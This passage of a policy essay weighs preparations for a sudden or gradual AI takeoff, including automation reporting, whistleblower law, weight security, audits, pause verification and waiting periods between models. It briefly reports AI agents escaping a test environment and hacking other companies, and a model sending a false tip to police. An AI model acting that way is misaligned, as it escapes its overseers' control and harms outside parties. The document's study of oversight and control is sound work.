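Clark was discussing timelines, but the same distinction applies to takeoff speed. Security and testing appear on both of his lists, at different strengths. A company can help fund an outside testing organisation and then release its model without waiting for the results, whereas a compulsory test can delay a product for months. So some "no regret" actions cause little disruption because they are weak. Clark himself wrote that his four actions would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived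 in late 2026 or 2027.

His chip factories and power stations also do badly on the fifth question, because they would give automated researchers more computing power for experiments, which could make takeoff faster.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, developed the idea of cheap early preparation into a strategy for governments. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

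- Within ten years, AI might change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They call such AI transformative.
- Nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do, or how best to gain its benefits and limit its risks.
- A technology with so much military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until transformative AI exists.

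People can accept all four whether they expect a sudden takeoff or a gradual one, so the strategy is a good candidate for a preparation that is useful at any takeoff speed. Most of the policies concern information and expertise. Companies would report to the government and publish some of what they know, the law would protect whistleblowers, and agencies would share information with each other and with allies. Governments would also pay for more testing of AI models, set security standards and hire more experts.

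Winter and Bullock also want laws that officials can update quickly. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading reasoning system. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed a new bill. For similar reasons, they oppose blocking state AI rules before Congress has decided what federal law should replace them.

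Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on these preparations. Even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, they write, a 5 percent chance of some improvement in humanity's most important transition would justify the expense a thousand times over. This argument is too strong, because it would justify almost unlimited spending on any possible catastrophe, which is the problem Sunstein raised for maximin. It also treats money as the main constraint, but Winter and Bullock report that governments are struggling to hire AI experts, partly because companies can pay many times as much, and an expert who joins one agency is not available to another.

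The most obvious objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that information gathering and hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with every recommendation but is less reassured, because a determined government can use a power well beyond what its drafters intended.

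Other critics would leave the work to private auditors and standard-setters. Winter and Bullock reply that the best-known proposals for private governance still need a competent public office to license and supervise the private regulators. A group of companies also can't force a member to follow a safety standard when billions of dollars are at stake.

In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) wrote that people who want stricter rules should still prefer this strategy to the status quo. One reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers. That problem is worst in a sudden takeoff. Suppose a law would do 20 points of good if officials used it in time, but they have only a one-in-four chance of doing so in a six-month takeoff. The law's expected value in that scenario is then 5 points, however well it is written. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation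 might stop being enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers had appeared. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point may be closer than it seemed when they published in April 2026.

### Reporting on automated research

Reports on how much AI research is automated would help show whether an intelligence explosion had begun. They also take little effort to produce. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. The administration never finished the rule, and the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

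*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which Clark summarises, presents a model in which economic growth becomes explosive if AI automates 17 percent of research on both software and hardware, or 20 percent of hardware research alone. Automating all software research and nothing else is only just enough. The results depend on rough estimates and concern economic growth rather than takeoff, but they suggest that a government should collect figures on automation from chip designers as well as from the companies that train models.

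The reports would also have to be frequent. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a framework under which leading developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. If the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with only high-level supervision kept growing as it did up to August 2026, it would rise from 26 percent in one report to 96 percent in the next. Monthly figures would give officials several chances to react in between, at little extra expense.

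Companies can report only the incidents they notice. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip ended up marked as spam, but a two-month delay would take up a third of a six-month takeoff and about 2 percent of an eight-year one.

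Anthropic's framework would require companies to report serious security incidents within 15 days. If the 15 days begin when a company notices an incident, the rule doesn't cover incidents that go unnoticed. A stronger rule would also require companies to monitor what their AI systems do and keep records that outsiders could inspect. This would cost far more than emailing a report every few months, but a company of Anthropic's size could still afford it.

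### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee can sometimes warn the government within days about something that a company's official reports leave out. Such a warning would be most valuable in a secret, sudden takeoff, when only a few dozen people might know what was happening.

American whistleblower law has gaps. California protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53, its AI transparency law, adds protection for people who disclose catastrophic risks. But Winter and Bullock point out that this extra protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address those risks, so an engineer who found evidence of danger while doing other work might not qualify. They support a federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, which would protect people who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger to the public even if their company has broken no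 law. Railway workers already have a similar protection.

The law would create few duties for companies. Its main drawbacks are that some former employees might bring frivolous lawsuits or use it to excuse taking trade secrets. Once Congress passed it, the law could work immediately at any takeoff speed. But it protects only the person who gives the warning. If nobody at the receiving agency understands the warning or has the power to inspect the company, the employee has taken a risk without getting the problem investigated.

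### Securing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. After a theft, the developer can no longer delay the model's release or restrict its use, and a pause would restrain only the developer. Protecting the weights therefore makes other preparations, such as pauses and restrictions on use, more useful.

Winter and Bullock recommend that the US government write detailed voluntary standards and require companies to meet them if they want federal contracts. This would help most in a gradual takeoff, when companies have time to comply. In a sudden takeoff, a developer racing to stay ahead might give up the contracts rather than spend time meeting the standards.

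Anthropic's recent experience suggests how long serious improvements to security and alignment take. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure weights and improve alignment. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the searching, and was using restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A company that began this work on the first day of a six-month takeoff could easily spend a quarter of the takeoff on it.

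If takeoff is gradual, strict security slows everyone's work for years, and Clark feared that companies would eventually abandon it. A company can leave the most disruptive steps until later if it has already redesigned its computer systems to allow them, so strict security doesn't have to be the bet that Clark thought it was.

Security can affect takeoff speed in opposite ways. It stops a rival from catching up by theft, but it can also make it easier for a company to hide an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo proposes that companies guard the weights but publish what their best internal systems can do, which would make an explosion harder to hide.

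### Evaluation and audits

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

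| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping its promises |

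Three months from signing to hiring an auditor is quick for a government initiative. However, Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. An audit could therefore last through an entire six-month takeoff.

Even a fast audit could take up much of a short takeoff. METR's staff spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, about two-fifths of the length of a six-month takeoff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes permanently placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Evaluators who already know the systems and the staff could report a problem in days.

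Testers would also need some power. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants government or licensed private testers to be able to block both a model's release and its training. Anthropic's framework would also have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. Under the accord, each company hires its own evaluator.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, opposes compulsory testing. Fortune (2026) quotes his prediction that a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American office that issues driving licences) would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. The queues could be a serious problem in a gradual takeoff, since a two-month delay for every model would add up over eight years. In a sudden takeoff, a delay might be what people needed, provided that foreign rivals were not about to take the lead.

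Governments could reduce this conflict by passing a rule now that takes effect only when AI research passes a set level of automation. Winter and Bullock call such rules if-then commitments. Testing would stay voluntary until then, but testers would have to be ready when the rule took effect, and at present they would not be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, found that policymakers would still have to build most of what a testing system needs, including ways to measure risk, thresholds for action and organisations to do the assessments. Paying for these now is useful at every takeoff speed. Voluntary audits mostly provide information, unlike compulsory delays, which are worthwhile only if the danger is real.

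### Emergency plans

In RAND's exercises, players faced with a rogue AI didn't know which machines the government could shut down. Officials can work that out in advance, along with who would make the decision, which experts they would call and how agencies would exchange secret information. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists to advise the government in an emergency. This could give officials expert help within hours, without the government having to match company salaries for years.

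Winter and Bullock deliberately left out wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. For years, much of the literature on AI governance focused on such powers because the classic catastrophe scenarios call for fast executive action. Winter and Bullock think the danger of governments abusing them has since become clearer. They cite a contract dispute in which, in their view, the Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its negotiating position. They admit that a president might need the same powers in a real emergency.

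A plan that tells officials to close a data centre is useless if they have no legal power to do so, and a legislature probably couldn't pass a law granting it during a six-month takeoff. One solution would be a narrow power that expires after a few weeks unless the legislature renews it, with a court able to review each use. This would be harder to abuse than a general emergency power, though Clark's warning about governments stretching their authority would still apply.

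Plans for communicating with other countries have fewer drawbacks. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline costs little, works at any takeoff speed, and might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

### Being able to pause

Developers can prepare for a pause without pausing yet. According to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Anthropic asked AI developers in June 2026, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July was similar and, as Zvi emphasised, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading developers to negotiate a framework for pacing AI that third parties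 could verify.

A single company can already pause its own work. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so it is unlikely to stop for long.

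### A waiting period between models

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies must slow the improvement of their models. In November he proposed a legally required waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh says the period would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, during which the new model may still do safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the company could lengthen the wait later.

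In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a fourteen-day wait far too short. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous level of ability, which makes it possible to estimate what a wait would achieve.

Suppose each generation takes 30 days of research by the previous model, so that the takeoff lasts six months without any waits. If all research stopped during each wait, the takeoff would lengthen by the full waiting time. In practice, the company would continue research with its older models. The last column of the table assumes that each model does research half as fast as its successor.

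| Waiting period | Length of takeoff if research stops during the wait | Length of takeoff if older models continue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 14 days | 8.8 months | 7.4 months |
| 60 days | 18 months | 12 months |
| 90 days | 24 months | About 14 months |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's own wait would add about six weeks to the takeoff, and a 60-day wait would double its length. Extending the wait from 60 days to 90 would add much less, because the older models finish designing the next generation before the wait ends. A waiting period could therefore give evaluators useful time, but it would probably not make a sudden takeoff last many years.

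The extra time could also be dangerous if only American companies waited. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the example, a 60-day wait adds six months, which could use up the whole lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls to preserve the lead. A long wait would be much safer if each country could check that the other was waiting too.

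Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the strategy of staying ahead because it encourages others to race. If he is right, a company's preparations could lengthen takeoff by two months while its efforts to stay ahead shorten it by more.

### Verifying a pause

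Plan A in *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, is an ambitious recent proposal for an international slowdown. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence that puts each side's computing power at risk.

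Larsen and colleagues wrote the plan as a detailed story because they think most AI policies look worse once someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. This "scenario scrutiny", as they call it, can expose a missing step that a list of recommendations would hide. But a single story doesn't show how a plan would do under other conditions, which Robust Decision Making is designed to test.

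The date of the agreement is one such condition. Lifland and Halstead, who co-wrote the scenario, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the scenario's agreement. The 2029 date is only illustrative, and the authors want governments to adopt something like Plan A soon. But countries that trust each other as little as the United States and China do could hardly put a treaty, inspectors and monitoring equipment in place within a six-month takeoff.

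Plan A also shows why the effect of a pause on takeoff speed is hard to predict. AI would advance much more slowly while the agreement lasted. If the agreement collapsed after several years, dozens of companies could all begin to race using the same public research. Takeoff might then be faster than it would have been without the agreement, so a plan for a pause also needs to cover what happens when it ends.

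Governments can develop ways to verify a pause in AI development without deciding to have one. For example, research on how to detect large training runs would cost little compared with a pause, because it restricts nobody until governments use the results. Unlike a voluntary pledge, these detection methods could quickly support strong restrictions.

### Resilience to attacks

Preparing hospitals, banks and power companies to withstand an attack still helps if a plan to control AI fails. After the July breach, Altman said developers might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

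That work is already behind, because AI systems now find software flaws faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent were marked as fixed.

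Anthropic did much better with the 18,000 problems in its own systems, where it had the staff, the access and a strong incentive to fix them. People who maintain widely used free software often have none of these. They have to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything, and then every user has to install it. A sudden takeoff would probably make the backlog worse, since finding flaws would speed up immediately while users such as hospitals would still have to schedule updates.

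Paying for more searches for software flaws would therefore do less good than paying maintainers, automating the tests for new fixes and replacing equipment that nobody can update. This work would help against ordinary criminals even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, so most of the money would not be wasted. It would take years to finish, but unlike a treaty, it does some good when half done, because each hospital that can treat patients without the internet gives attackers one less target.

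Stockpiles of masks and spare capacity to make vaccines would help against a biological attack, and they would also be useful in a natural pandemic. A country can buy masks within months, but building a vaccine factory and training its staff could take longer than a sudden takeoff, so a government that waited for evidence of danger would at best have the masks in time.

### Preparations that suit one speed

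A crash alignment plan is a plan for making AI safe within months, using whatever methods and AI systems exist at the time. Clymer's plan to prepare for automating safety research is one version. Anthropic has also begun to move in this direction by shifting dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

In a sudden takeoff, a crash plan might be the only alignment work that used the most dangerous systems. It would be much less valuable in a gradual takeoff, because researchers would replace its methods several times before those systems arrived. The plan might also make a sudden takeoff more likely if a company's leaders treated it as permission to hurry. But a company can limit the wasted effort by keeping the plan short, rehearsing it once or twice a year and moving staff back if progress slows.

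Slow field-building means founding research centres, designing degree courses and training people who will later train others. It could multiply safety work in a gradual takeoff, as Ord argued, but a doctoral programme that opened in 2027 would produce few graduates before the early 2030s. If a sudden takeoff began in 2028, the programme would have taken time that experienced researchers could have spent on safety work.

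Some training depends less on takeoff speed. A three-month course for experienced software engineers could add people to a company's safety team before a takeoff ended, and the same people could stay in the field for decades if the takeoff was gradual. The reserve corps is similar, since its members already have the skills.

### Comparing the preparations

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that takeoff has not yet begun.

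| Preparation | Benefit if sudden | Benefit if gradual | Cost if never needed | Time to build | Effect on takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on automated research | High if monthly, low if half-yearly | High | Low | Months | Little |
| Whistleblower protection | High if an agency can act on warnings | Moderate | Very low | However long the law takes to pass | Little |
| Security of model weights | High | High | Moderate, or high for the strictest measures | Months to years | Slows thieves, but may help a secret project |
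| Outside evaluation and audit | Low unless evaluators are already inside and can block training | High | Low if voluntary, higher if compulsory | One to three years | Slows it if evaluators can block training |
| Government emergency plans | High if officials have the legal power to act | Moderate | Low | Less than a year | Little |
| Ability to pause and verify a pause | Very high if ready | High | Moderate | Years | Slows it, unless a pause collapses |
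| Resilience to cyber and biological attack | Moderate | High | Low, because other threats justify much of it | Months to years | Little |
| Crash alignment plan | High if it works at all | Low | Moderate | Months | May speed it up |
| Slow field-building | Almost none | High | Moderate | Five years or more | Little |

Governments can justify starting any of the first seven preparations without an accurate forecast of takeoff speed. But several would be very useful in a sudden takeoff only if governments added something more demanding, such as evaluators who can stop a training run or officials with the legal power to shut down a data centre. A government that chose only the least demanding version of each could adopt all seven and still have very little that worked within six months.

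Governments should decide which preparations to start first largely by how long each one takes. A government could require monthly reports within a few months, even if it had to begin with a voluntary agreement. Developing a way to verify a pause could take years, so each year of delay makes it less likely to be ready for a takeoff that starts soon. Governments should begin the technical work now, even if they disagree about whether they will ever want a pause.
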